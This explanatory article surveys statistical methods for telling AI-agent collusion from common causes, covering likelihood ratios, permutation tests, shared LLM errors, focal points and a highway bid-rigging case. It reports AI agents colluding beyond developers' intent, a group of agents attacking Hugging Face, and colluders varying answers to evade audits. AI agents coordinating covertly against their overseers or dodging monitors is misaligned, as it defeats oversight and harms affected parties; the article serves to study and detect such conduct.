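# Statistical Evidence of Collusion Among AI Agents: What Correlated Actions Do and Do Not Show

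## Correlation, common causes and the weighing of evidence

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal on someone's behalf and chooses its own steps. Some agents set prices in online shops, while others write software, look things up on the web or check one another's work. Most recent agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it is given. When several agents work side by side, their actions are often correlated, meaning that knowing what one agent did helps an observer predict what another did.

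Correlated actions can be a sign of collusion, but they can also occur because two agents run on the same model, read the same news or face the same costs. Economists have worked for decades on ways to tell these causes apart, mostly in the study of cartels (groups of firms that agree to keep prices up), and AI researchers now use their methods. What these methods can establish depends on how collusion is defined, and researchers disagree about the definition.

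### Definitions of collusion

Economists identify collusion by firms' strategies. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagines two online sellers whose managers each hand their pricing to a learning program. Neither manager knows about the other's program or understands her own. Eventually both sellers' prices and profits rise above the competitive level. To decide whether this is collusion, Harrington looks for a causal link between what a firm charges today and what its rivals will charge tomorrow. High prices alone are not enough, since firms could also get them by lobbying a government for a price floor. A simple collusive rule is to charge the high price as long as everyone has done so, and to return to the competitive price once anybody undercuts. Such a rule rewards high prices and punishes low ones. A firm gains from following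 it only if it believes that its rivals follow one too, so Harrington concludes that collusion involves a mutual understanding. Whether that understanding is unlawful depends on how the firms reached it.

High prices can occur without any such scheme. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) gives the example of shoppers who face a small search cost for each additional shop they visit. All the shops may then charge the monopoly price even in a single round of trade, when there are no later rounds in which to punish anyone.

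People who investigate incidents with AI agents care less about the agents' strategy than about whether their cooperation was permitted. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes some 18,000 posts that AI agents left on public websites. It says that the agents colluded, meaning that they cooperated for an advantage on their task "in a way their developers did not intend". This definition requires neither a punishment scheme nor a victim. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion* defines the term more broadly still, as undesired cooperation, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses nearly the same words. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of language-model agents, defines the undesired behavior more exactly, as a coalition steering a joint task away from the designer's objective.

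Some definitions of collusion also require secrecy. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires that agents coordinate secretly, depart from the designer's rules and benefit at the expense of others. It also allows the coordination to be tacit and to emerge from shared incentives, which comes close to counting any two agents with the same goal as colluders. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has a similar definition, in which tacit collusion arises through observation and imitation, and says that explicit and tacit collusion are hard to distinguish in AI agents.

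The forum post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that the word "collusion" expresses only the speaker's disapproval. On this view, firms in a cartel have solved a coordination problem, and the rest of us object because customers pay for it. Commenters replied that a collusive agreement is a secret one. A case from 2026 counts against that reply. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and people call it collusion even though outside investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to hide from humans.

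Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, define collusion with statistical testing in mind. They start from earlier work by Foxabbott and others, who ask whether the colluders' utilities rise while the victims' utilities fall. Rose and colleagues object that nobody knows whether a language model has coherent utilities, and they let the platform's operator decide which actions are harmful. Under their full definition, the agents communicate, take harmful actions as a result, and stop taking them if someone removes the communication. Testing the last condition requires an intervention, in which an experimenter changes one thing, such as a message or a partner, and watches whether the agents respond. Since a monitor often cannot rerun events, Rose and colleagues fall back on a weaker version in which communication and harmful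 action need only go together. This version is practical but protects less against error, because two agents may exchange messages about a task and then each do the same harmful thing for reasons of their own.

Under a definition that covers both markets and software, two or more agents collude when they act on a shared understanding to gain something that the rules, or the people they answer to, do not allow. They need not act in secret or have an explicit agreement. A record of their actions can show the shared understanding only indirectly.

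### Three explanations of the same match

Suppose that two agents sell the same book and raise its price on the same morning.

Two sellers that raise their prices together may have acted independently in response to a common cause, such as a wholesaler charging both of them more. Chassang and Ortner stress that a rise in every firm's costs raises every price even under full competition. Language-model agents have more possible common causes. Two agents may have the same weights (the numbers inside the model that training has fixed), the same instructions or the same documents to work from, and even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

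Tacit coordination would produce the same pair of price rises. Each agent has watched the other for weeks, learned that the other follows both price rises and cuts, and settled into the pattern. The agents send no messages and coordinate through their actions alone. Harrington's reward and punishment fits this case exactly. Rose and colleagues also count it as communication, because their definition includes observing another agent's past actions.

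Another possible explanation is that the agents communicated and agreed. They may have used a channel that their developers provided, a shared file, or a web page that happened to accept text.

The three explanations look alike on the morning itself, but they differ in what would happen under an intervention. If an experimenter gives one agent a new partner that runs on the same model and sees the same wholesale price, a match that comes from a common cause should persist. Tacit coordination should weaken once the agents can no longer see each other's prices, and an agreement that needs fresh messages should weaken once the channel closes. These are only tendencies, because an agent may remember an old agreement and a copy may guess what another copy would do. Shared weights therefore complicate the evidence, since they make an innocent match more likely and may also make it easier for two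 agents to coordinate without exchanging messages.

Chassang and Ortner caution that behaviour that looks irrational for an agent acting alone need not be collusive. A firm that seems to give up profit may be part of a cartel, but it may also have mistaken beliefs about its rivals or have made an error.

### Conditional independence

There is an exact way to say that a common cause accounts for a correlation. Let A be the action of one agent, B the action of the other, and C everything that both of them received from outside: the weights, the prompt, the task, the market news. If the agents act independently given C, then

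P(A,B|C) = P(A|C) × P(B|C)

The left side is the probability of the two actions together, given C, and the right side is the product of their separate probabilities, also given C. When the two sides are equal, the actions are conditionally independent, meaning that an observer who already knows C learns nothing more about one agent's action by seeing the other's.

Two copies of one model can satisfy the equation and still match nearly all the time. A language model usually produces text by computing a probability for each possible next word and drawing one at random. If the model gives a certain answer with probability 0.8, two copies with separate random draws both give it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, without any contact. If the randomness is turned off, or both copies use the same random seed, the copies return identical answers. Each answer then has probability 1 given C, and the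 equation becomes 1 = 1 × 1. Perfect correlation is therefore compatible with conditional independence, and a test for collusion has to detect agreement beyond what C produces.

In practice the observer knows only part of C. Suppose two copies choose among ten options and share a favourite, which each picks 80% of the time, but the observer has no idea which option it is. For the observer, each agent picks option 7 with probability 0.1, so if the choices were independent, the chance that both pick it would be 0.01. The correct figure is about 0.064. The excess comes entirely from the unknown favourite, and an observer who attributed it to contact between the agents would be wrong.

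The opposite mistake is to include too much in C. Two sellers that coordinate tacitly base each price on past prices. If C includes the whole price history, their current choices may well be independent given C, and the test will then miss the coordination. The same happens if C includes an instruction to collude that somebody wrote into both prompts.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Conditional independence describes a world without contact. To weigh evidence, one has to compare that world with another. The likelihood ratio does so:

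likelihood ratio = P(evidence | collusion) / P(evidence | no collusion)

A ratio of 20 means that the evidence is twenty times as probable if the agents colluded. The lower half of the fraction comes from the null model, the stated account of how the data would look if the agents had not colluded. The ratio then updates the odds by Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds of collusion before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Odds of 1 to 999 correspond to a probability of 1 in 1,000. Priors can come from audits of similar systems, or from what is known about the agents' opportunities and motives. The prior is often the weakest number in the calculation, but it cannot be left out. Chassang and Ortner note that courts in effect judge by posterior odds. They attach rough thresholds to the legal standards of proof,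 with odds of 1 for a preponderance of evidence, 2 for clear and convincing evidence and 10 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. They also point out that if nobody ever colludes, the prior is zero and no evidence, however suspicious, can raise it.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Rose and colleagues set out, gives a technical reason to prefer the likelihood ratio over other measures of suspicion. When both hypotheses are fully specified, a test that raises an alarm once this ratio passes a threshold catches the most true cases of any test with the same rate of false alarms.

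### Five matches among ten options

In each of five tasks, two agents choose from the same ten options, and their choices match every time. Assume that colluding agents would always match, so the probability of this record under collusion is 1, and that the prior odds of collusion are 1 to 999.

The first null model assumes that innocent agents choose uniformly among ten options. Whatever the first agent picks, the second matches it with probability 0.1. Five matches in a row have probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and the likelihood ratio is 100,000. The posterior odds of collusion are 100,000 to 999, or about 100 to 1. Collusion is then about 99% probable, which would meet all of the legal thresholds.

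Now suppose that innocent agents share a favourite option in each task. Each agent picks it 80% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine options. Two agents both pick the favourite with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and they match on one of the other nine with probability 9 × (0.2/9)² ≈ 0.0044. The probability that they match is therefore about 0.6444 on one task and 0.6444⁵ ≈ 0.11 on all five. The likelihood ratio drops from 100,000 to about 9, so the posterior odds of collusion are about 9 to 999, a probability of about 1%.

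Nothing about the agents' record has changed between the two calculations. Only the account of innocent behaviour has, and the result is very sensitive to it:

| How often an innocent agent picks the shared favourite | Chance of a match in one task | Chance of five matches | Likelihood ratio | Probability of collusion, from prior odds of 1 to 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (uniform choice) | 0.10 | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 99% |
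| 50% | 0.28 | 0.0017 | 605 | 38% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.11 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 0.17% |
| 100% (identical answers) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |

An analyst therefore has to measure the agents' habits before five matches mean much, for instance by running each agent alone on the same tasks many times. More tasks also help, but slowly. With uniform choice, three matches bring the odds to even, while with an 80% favourite it takes sixteen. If the agents always give identical answers, no number of matches is enough, because the likelihood ratio stays at 1.

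The strength of the evidence also depends on which options the agents match on. Suppose that a colluding pair chooses each option as often as a single innocent agent would, including the favourite 80% of the time. A match on the favourite then has probability 0.8 under collusion and 0.64 without it, so it multiplies the odds of collusion by only 1.25. A match on one particular unpopular option multiplies them by 45. The same count of five matches, if four are on favourites and one is on an unpopular option, gives a ratio of about 110 and a 10% probability of collusion.

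The assumption that colluders always match is also questionable. Colluders who expected an audit might deliberately differ now and then, and if they matched only 90% of the time, the ratio of 9 would fall to about 5.

### P-values, detectors and shuffled labels

Many studies report a p-value instead of a likelihood ratio. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In the example with uniform choice it is 0.00001. This does not mean there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the agents are innocent. That chance also depends on how common collusion is and how probable the record would be under collusion, and neither affects the p-value. With prior odds of collusion of 1 to 999, the chance of innocence is about 1%, roughly a thousand times the p-value. If only one pair in a million colludes, it is 91%. A tiny p-value is a reason to reject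 the null model, but if that model was uniform choice, the agents may simply favour the same option without colluding.

Other terms describe how a detector performs over many cases. Take the rule "flag every pair that matches in all five tasks". Its recall is the share of true collusion cases that it flags, assumed here to be 100%. Its false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, which is 0.001% if innocent agents choose uniformly and 11% if they have the 80% favourite. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random collusive case scores above a random innocent one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the score is the number of matches, and innocent agents have the 80% favourite, the AUROC is about 0.94. At the prior used above, however, a pair with five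 matches has only a 1% probability of collusion. When collusion is rare, most flagged pairs can be innocent even if the detector ranks cases well.

A permutation test requires fewer assumptions about how agents choose. The analyst counts the matches between two agents' choices, then shuffles one agent's choices many times and records how often the shuffled order gives at least as many matches. This accounts for an agent's constant preference for one option without the analyst having to estimate it. Suppose both agents chose options 3, 3, 7, 3 and 9, in that order. The second agent's five choices can be arranged in 120 orders, and 6 of them reproduce all five matches, so the p-value is 6/120, or 0.05. If both agents had picked option 3 every time, every order would give five matches and the p-value would be 1.

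If the favourite changes from task to task because the best answer changes, shuffling across tasks removes the agreement this causes along with any agreement due to collusion, so innocent agents will look guilty. A better shuffle compares each agent with agents from other runs of the same task, which it could not have contacted. Choosing what to shuffle means choosing a null model, as choosing the 80% figure did.

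A monitor seldom knows in advance which agents might be colluding, so it has to search many possible groups. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 subgroups of two or more. If each agent independently chooses the same favourite option 80% of the time, about five of the 45 pairs will match in all five tasks by chance. Rose and colleagues consider either taking the largest likelihood ratio over all subgroups, with a threshold high enough to allow for the search, or averaging the ratios. They know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength.

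The other complication is repeated testing. A monitor that computes an ordinary p-value after every task, and stops at the first alarming one, will eventually flag innocent agents. Rose and colleagues describe a remedy that goes back to Abraham Wald's sequential tests of the 1940s. The monitor multiplies together the likelihood ratios from successive tasks and raises an alarm only when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate it will accept. If the null model is true, the average value of this product stays at 1, and Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 100 to at most 1%. In the ten-option example, each match multiplies the product by 10 if the null model is uniform choice, so an alarm at 100 takes two matches. If the null model includes the shared favourite, each match multiplies it by only 1.55, and the alarm takes eleven. The guarantee holds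 only if the null model is true. A monitor that assumes uniform choice when the agents share the 80% favourite will flag 42% of innocent pairs after two tasks.

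## Wrong answers that language models share

The ten-option example assumed how often innocent agents match. For real language models we have measurements, because several organisations give the same multiple-choice questions to hundreds of models and publish the answers. Each model answers alone, so any agreement beyond chance must come from common causes. Wrong answers are the most useful here because two good models often give the same correct answer just because it is correct. A question usually has several wrong answers, so when two models choose the same one, their agreement needs another explanation.

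### Agreement when both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed about 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the agreement expected by chance to 12.7%, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than expected by chance.

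An investigator who assumed blind choice as the null model would greatly overestimate how strongly such matches indicate collusion. Suppose that colluding models always give the same wrong answer, and that two models agree on each of ten HELM questions that both got wrong. The likelihood ratio for collusion is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, under blind choice, but only about 165 with the measured average agreement rate of 0.6.

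Some pairs of models agree much more than others. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with an agreement rate about 0.07 higher, and sharing a base architecture with a rate about 0.08 higher. Accuracy also mattered, and on HELM it mattered more than a shared developer. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average had an agreement rate about 0.135 higher than two average models, while sharing a developer was associated with an increase of only 0.02. The questions may be part of the reason, because some wrong options are close to the right answer and models that nearly get the question right tend to choose them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike.

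Company names are a poor guide to whether models are independent. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Agreement of this kind can also look like a blacklist to a rejected job applicant. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. But some of the résumés were presumably a poor fit for the job, so random ranking is again too weak a null model.

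### Chance agreement, question by question

The near misses call for a baseline that differs from question to question. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate one from the behaviour of other models. They had 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok, answer the questions of ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair they took all combinations of answers in which at least one model was wrong, and computed the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They compare this observed rate with an expected one:

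expected = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, if their errors are independent. The factor h is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are the same. Tieman and Markou estimate h for each question from the other 36 models and average over questions. The corrected agreement κ is 0 when a pair agrees as often as expected and 1 when it always agrees.

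Suppose two models each answer 100 questions with four options and get half of them wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 25 questions and at least one is wrong on 75. Suppose they give the same wrong answer on 15, so the observed rate is 15/75 = 0.20. If all wrong options were equally attractive, h would be 1/3, the expected rate would be 0.11 and κ would be 0.10, which suggests a link between the models. But suppose other models gave five wrong answers to a typical question, four of them B and one C. Two of these five, drawn at random, match with probability (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. With h = 0.6, the expected rate is 0.20 and κ is 0, because the two models agree no more than the general popularity of certain wrong options would predict.

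In the actual data some excess remained, with κ averaging around 0.14. This is weaker evidence of a special link between models than it seems. The formula corrects for tempting options but not for some questions being harder than others, because the error rates p₁ and p₂ are averages over a whole benchmark. If each model in the example instead had an 80% chance of error on each question in the harder half and a 20% chance on each in the easier half, both would be wrong on 34 questions instead of 25, and at least one would be wrong on 66. With h still at 0.6, they would share about 20 wrong answers, and κ would be 0.14 even though the models answer each question independently. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure combines how often a pair fails together with how often it then picks the same wrong answer.

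The differences between pairs are more informative than the average. Tieman and Markou also collected each model's responses to 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to measure how alike two models write. Two texts that share many patterns take little more space compressed together than one takes alone. Pairs with the most similar writing had a mean κ of 0.167 on the benchmarks, compared with 0.086 for the least similar pairs. The relation held on all ten benchmarks after they controlled for accuracy and for similarity of meaning, though it was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 between compression distance and κ). An investigator without access to two agents' weights could therefore learn something about their expected agreement from their ordinary output. However, the measure needs care, because the correlation ran slightly the other way before Tieman and Markou removed the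 part of the distance that comes from how often each character occurs.

### Forecasting errors

Models from different companies also make similar errors when they predict real events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors had a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly and with extreme confidence. The average correlation changed only from 0.77 to 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise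 added.

The correlations do not establish this, because both forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters each draw a probability at random between 0 and 1, without knowing anything about the question or each other. If half the questions resolve as yes, the outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of about 0.083. The correlation between their errors is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75, almost the figure Spiro reports. If both forecasters always gave a probability very close to 50%, their errors would have a correlation near 1.

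The models were better than random, so 0.75 is not the right baseline for them either, but it shows that a high correlation means little by itself. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters from earlier research. A fair comparison would use the same questions for both. It would also help to compute the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no, which holds the outcome fixed. Any remaining correlation could still come from public evidence that misled everybody.

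### Shared seeds, prompts and answer letters

Copies of a single model should be right or wrong independently if their random draws are separate. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested this by running small open models, of up to 8 billion parameters, through the same questions 30 to 100 times. If something links the answers within a run, a model will tend to get certain questions right together in some runs and wrong together in others. Ali computed the correlation between every two questions across runs and then the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which grows when many questions are correlated.

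In twelve sets of runs, every answer had its own random seed, and the largest eigenvalue stayed within the range that independent answers produce. Ali then gave all answers in a run of the model Qwen2.5-7B the same seed, and the largest eigenvalue rose to 10.0, compared with a limit of about 2.7 for noise alone. It rose because the program that draws each next word used the same random numbers for every question, so a draw that favoured the letter B on one question also favoured B on the others. The number of correct answers per run still looked normal, because a run that leaned towards B gained on some questions and lost on others.

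Each question in such a run is like one agent in a fleet, with the same weights and seed as the others but its own task. If an operator gives every agent in a fleet the same seed, the agents may tend to favour the same option today and a different one tomorrow, without any contact. A shared prompt can have the same effect. When Ali put the same five worked examples before every question in a run, Llama-3-8B tended to copy the examples' answer letters. Qwen2.5-7B did not copy the letters, but its runs that shared an example still agreed more than runs that shared none.

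Ali also compared 24 different models on 500 questions. Strong models get most questions right and weak ones get few right, which alone makes results on different questions correlate, so independence is the wrong null model. Ali's null model therefore gives each model a level of skill and each question a difficulty. The data still showed a pattern that this null model didn't explain. When Ali moved the answer options to new positions, the pattern followed the letter of the correct answer and hardly followed the question. Much of the pattern came from a single model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A in 81% of its replies.

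One remedy is to count an answer as correct only if the model chooses the right option in each of the four positions. A guess based on a fixed preference among letters passes this check at most once in 256 times. After this correction only a marginal excess remained, which Ali links to two pairs of near-duplicates (successive releases of the same Phi and Llama models) and, less certainly, to Llama-3.2-1B. This is compatible with what Kim and colleagues found, because Ali records only whether an answer is right and not which wrong option a model chose. In simulations, the tests within one model usually missed a link confined to nine questions, so they could also miss an arrangement that affected only a few decisions.

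### Focal points

Agents can also match on purpose without contact, when each tries to choose what the other will choose. The economist Thomas Schelling called the options that make this possible focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. People often converge on 1, 50 or 100, which stand out even though a match on any number wins the same prize.

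Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, separate this from habit by changing the instruction. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name, for example, a city, a colour or a positive number. One version of the task simply requested an answer. Another promised a reward if the answer matched that of an unseen partner, and another promised it if the two answers differed. Each model answered each question 50 times per version, with no memory of earlier answers. The table gives the average chance that two answers agree:

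| Instruction | Copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Match your partner | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differ from your partner | 27% | 9% | 4% |

Most of the agreement between copies is habit, since they agree 58% of the time even without a reward for matching. The reward added 14 percentage points for copies, 16 for different models and 17 for people. Copies had less room to improve, but these figures show no sign that models are unusually good at the strategic part of the task.

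The two versions with a partner also told the models to think thoroughly, while the plain version did not, and longer thought might by itself change how varied the answers are. For one Claude model, agreement fell from 89% to 79% when it was supposed to match. The specific answers are better evidence that the models were trying to match. They gave the number 1 in 5.8% of cases when asked simply for a positive number, and in 78.8% when they had to match a partner. A habit of saying 1 cannot explain this difference, so an auditor might look for agents that agree on an option each of them seldom picks alone.

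Agents may also match when they are trying not to. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time when they had a reason to differ, and copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. The models could list plenty of valid answers, and agreement between copies dropped to 12% when each model was asked to write a long list and pick from it at random. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy made little difference on average.

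Language models can have quite different focal points from people. Aharon and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and told them to pick an option, guess a partner's choice or coordinate. The models agreed more than people did when told only to pick an option. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose centrally placed options. With more reasoning, one model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Giving each agent its own order of options takes an investigator little effort and should prevent matches that depend on position.

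### A null model for AI agents

An investigator who runs copies of the suspected agents in isolation to measure their habits should give them the same weights, instructions, documents, tools and tasks as the originals. The copies also need the same arrangement of random seeds. If the originals shared a seed and the copies did not, the originals' extra agreement would look like collusion. The investigator should record how often the isolated agents match on each task, and on which option, because an average over tasks hides the wrong answers that the agents tend to share. If the agents run on different models, the null model has to allow for each model's ability, the difficulty of each task and the possibility that two models are near-duplicates under different names. The same applies to pricing agents built on the same model.

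If the original instructions mention a partner, the investigator also needs a set of runs without that mention. The difference in matching rates between the two sets estimates how much of the matching is strategic. Without the second set, focal-point matching would be counted in the baseline as innocent, because two copies run with separate seeds still choose independently, given their weights and instructions, even when they try to match each other.

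The figures of Ballestero and colleagues suggest that, if colluders always matched, one match on an average question would multiply the odds of collusion by roughly 7 for two people, 2.7 for two different models and only 1.7 for two copies of one model.

A baseline of this kind cannot show that agents did not collude. Colluding agents will not match more often than the baseline if they coordinate only where innocent agents would have matched anyway. If the baseline comes from other agents in the same system, as in the method of Tieman and Markou, and those agents are colluding too, their collusion will be treated as normal behavior. Matching clearly above the baseline does not prove contact either, because two agents may have an unrecorded common cause, such as both being derived from the same undisclosed model.

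## Bids for highway contracts: a Bayesian comparison of competition and collusion

Bids for the same road contract also have common causes, since construction firms read the same plans, buy oil and gravel from the same suppliers and pay similar wages. An investigator can run a language model in isolation to measure its habits, but nobody can do this with a construction firm, so economists have to work out from the bids themselves how innocent firms would behave. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, did this for road repairs in the American Midwest, and then computed posterior probabilities for competition and for two suspected cartels.

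They built on work by Robert Porter and Douglas Zona, who had studied bidding by known cartels. Cartel members who had agreed to lose a contract sent in high "phantom" bids to make the bidding look competitive. Porter and Zona found that cartel members bid less aggressively than other firms and that their bids were more correlated with each other. In 1993 they also proposed a test that estimates what predicts the lowest bid and, separately, what predicts the ranking of all the bids. The two estimates should agree under competition, but collusion can make them differ because phantom bids need not follow costs.

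### The contracts

The contracts were for seal coating, which means spreading oil and crushed rock over a road to make it last longer. Public agencies awarded each contract in a first-price sealed-bid auction. Each firm submitted a price without seeing the other bids, and the lowest bidder did the work for the price it bid. A higher markup over cost brings more profit if the firm wins but makes winning less likely.

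Bajari and Ye had data on 495 contracts from 1994 to 1998 in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota, worth $92.8 million in total. Ninety-eight firms bid at least once, and contracts most often received three bids. The industry had a history of collusion. The owner of the largest firm, Astech (firm 2 in the data), had received a one-year prison sentence for bid rigging in the mid-1980s, and the owners of two other firms had paid fines for rigging bids with Astech.

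### Testing for conditional independence

Bajari and Ye assume that each firm privately estimates its own cost, and that these estimates are independent across firms given public information. This information, C in the earlier notation, includes each firm's distance from the site and how much work it has already taken on. A competing firm bases its bid on its own cost estimate and C, so competing bids should also be independent given C.

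To remove the effect of known costs, they used a regression on 450 bids for 138 contracts that had an engineer's cost estimate:

bid / estimate = β₀ + β₁ × own distance + β₂ × own used capacity + β₃ × most free capacity of any rival + β₄ × distance of the nearest rival + β₅ × past work in the state + error

The distances are in logarithms. Each contract had its own constant, to allow for anything that raised the cost of the job for every firm. Each of the eleven largest firms also had its own constant and coefficients β₁ to β₄. In a simpler version with common coefficients, a fully booked firm bid higher than an idle one by about 17% of the engineer's estimate.

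The test of conditional independence looks at what the regression leaves unexplained. If r is the correlation between two firms' errors on the n contracts for which both bid, then

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(n − 3)

has roughly a standard normal distribution when the true correlation is zero. A value beyond ±1.96 rejects independence at the 5% level. Firms 2 and 4 both bid on 67 contracts and their errors had a correlation of −0.52, so z is −4.7 and the p-value is about 3 in a million. A negative correlation is what phantom bidding could produce, since one partner bids high whenever the other makes a serious low bid.

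Four of the 23 pairs tested failed, compared with about one expected by chance. Bajari and Ye set aside three of the four because the firms worked in different submarkets and met no more than two or three times a year on average, which left only the pair of firms 2 and 4.

But the right baseline for these correlations is probably negative, not zero. When every contract has its own constant, the errors on each contract must add up to zero, so a high error for one firm forces the others' errors down. If three firms bid independently and their errors vary equally, the errors of any two will have a correlation of −0.5. With four firms, the correlation will be −0.33. The contracts in the regression drew 3.3 bids on average, and −0.52 does not differ significantly from either figure. The regression may have produced much of the correlation that made firms 2 and 4 look suspicious.

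### Testing for exchangeability

Under competition, a firm should respond to its rivals' costs, not their identities. Suppose its nearest rival is 50 miles from the site and has half its capacity free. The firm should bid the same amount whether that rival is firm A or firm B. Bajari and Ye call this property exchangeability, because two firms that exchanged locations and order books should also exchange bids. If the firm has an agreement with A, it will bid less aggressively against A than against B.

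A full test would estimate a separate coefficient for each rival:

bid of firm i = β₀ + βᵢ × own distance + Σⱼ ηᵢⱼ × distance of rival j + error

Exchangeability requires all the ηᵢⱼ to be equal, so that moving any one rival farther away has the same effect on firm i's bid. It also requires the coefficients to be the same for every firm i. With only 138 contracts, Bajari and Ye could not estimate so many numbers. They returned to their first regression and tested whether two firms had the same four coefficients β₁ to β₄. They fitted it once with separate coefficients and once with the pair sharing them, and computed

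F = [(S₁ − S₀)/k] / [S₀/(T − m)]

Here S₀ is the sum of squared errors with separate coefficients, S₁ is the larger sum with shared coefficients, k is the number of restrictions (four for a pair), T is the number of bids, and m is the number of coefficients. A large F means sharing the coefficients makes the fit much worse.

Firms 2 and 5 were the only pair to fail, with a p-value of 0.004. If the 23 tests were independent and the firms innocent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 9%. The eleven large firms also narrowly failed a joint test, with a p-value of 0.047. Failure means that firms respond to costs differently, which could result from collusion or from differences between their businesses. A firm with cheaper trucks, for example, would raise its bid less for a distant site.

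### Posterior probabilities from expert priors

Bajari and Ye treated the two pairs only as candidates and compared three models: all firms compete, firms 2 and 4 collude, or firms 2 and 5 collude. In the collusive models, the partners compare costs before the auction. The lower-cost partner bids seriously, and the other stays out or submits a phantom bid. The partners need some way to share the gains, and people in the industry said that before the early 1980s firms had paid each other in cash or through false invoices for equipment rental.

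Each model implies a different cost behind the same bid. For a firm that maximises expected profit,

cost = bid − 1/(h₁ + h₂ + …)

where each h is one rival's probability density at that bid, divided by the probability that the rival bids higher. Suppose a firm bids $100,000 against two rivals, and each has an h of 0.1 per thousand dollars. This means that raising the bid by $1,000 would give each rival roughly a 10% chance of undercutting it. If all three compete, the markup is 1/0.2 = 5 thousand dollars and the cost is $95,000. If one rival is a cartel partner, only the other counts, so the markup is 1/0.1 = 10 thousand dollars and the cost is $90,000. A collusive model therefore needs larger markups to explain the same bids.

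Bajari and Ye asked two experienced bidders which markups were realistic. Averaging their answers gave a distribution with a quarter of markups below 3%, half below 5%, three quarters below 7% and 99% below 15%. Bajari and Ye drew random markups from this distribution, subtracted them from the actual bids and fitted a regression to the resulting costs, which gave a prior distribution for each firm's costs. They then calculated how well the costs implied by each model agreed with this prior. The average of this measure over many random draws is the model's marginal likelihood, the P(evidence | hypothesis) term in Bayes' rule.

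| | All compete | Firms 2 and 4 collude | Firms 2 and 5 collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median markup | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| Markup exceeded in 20% of cases | 10% | 16% | 18% |
| Markup exceeded in 10% of cases | 24% | 34% | 58% |
| Bids that imply a negative cost | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Natural logarithm of marginal likelihood | 163.4 | −185.6 | −186.6 |
| Posterior probability | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

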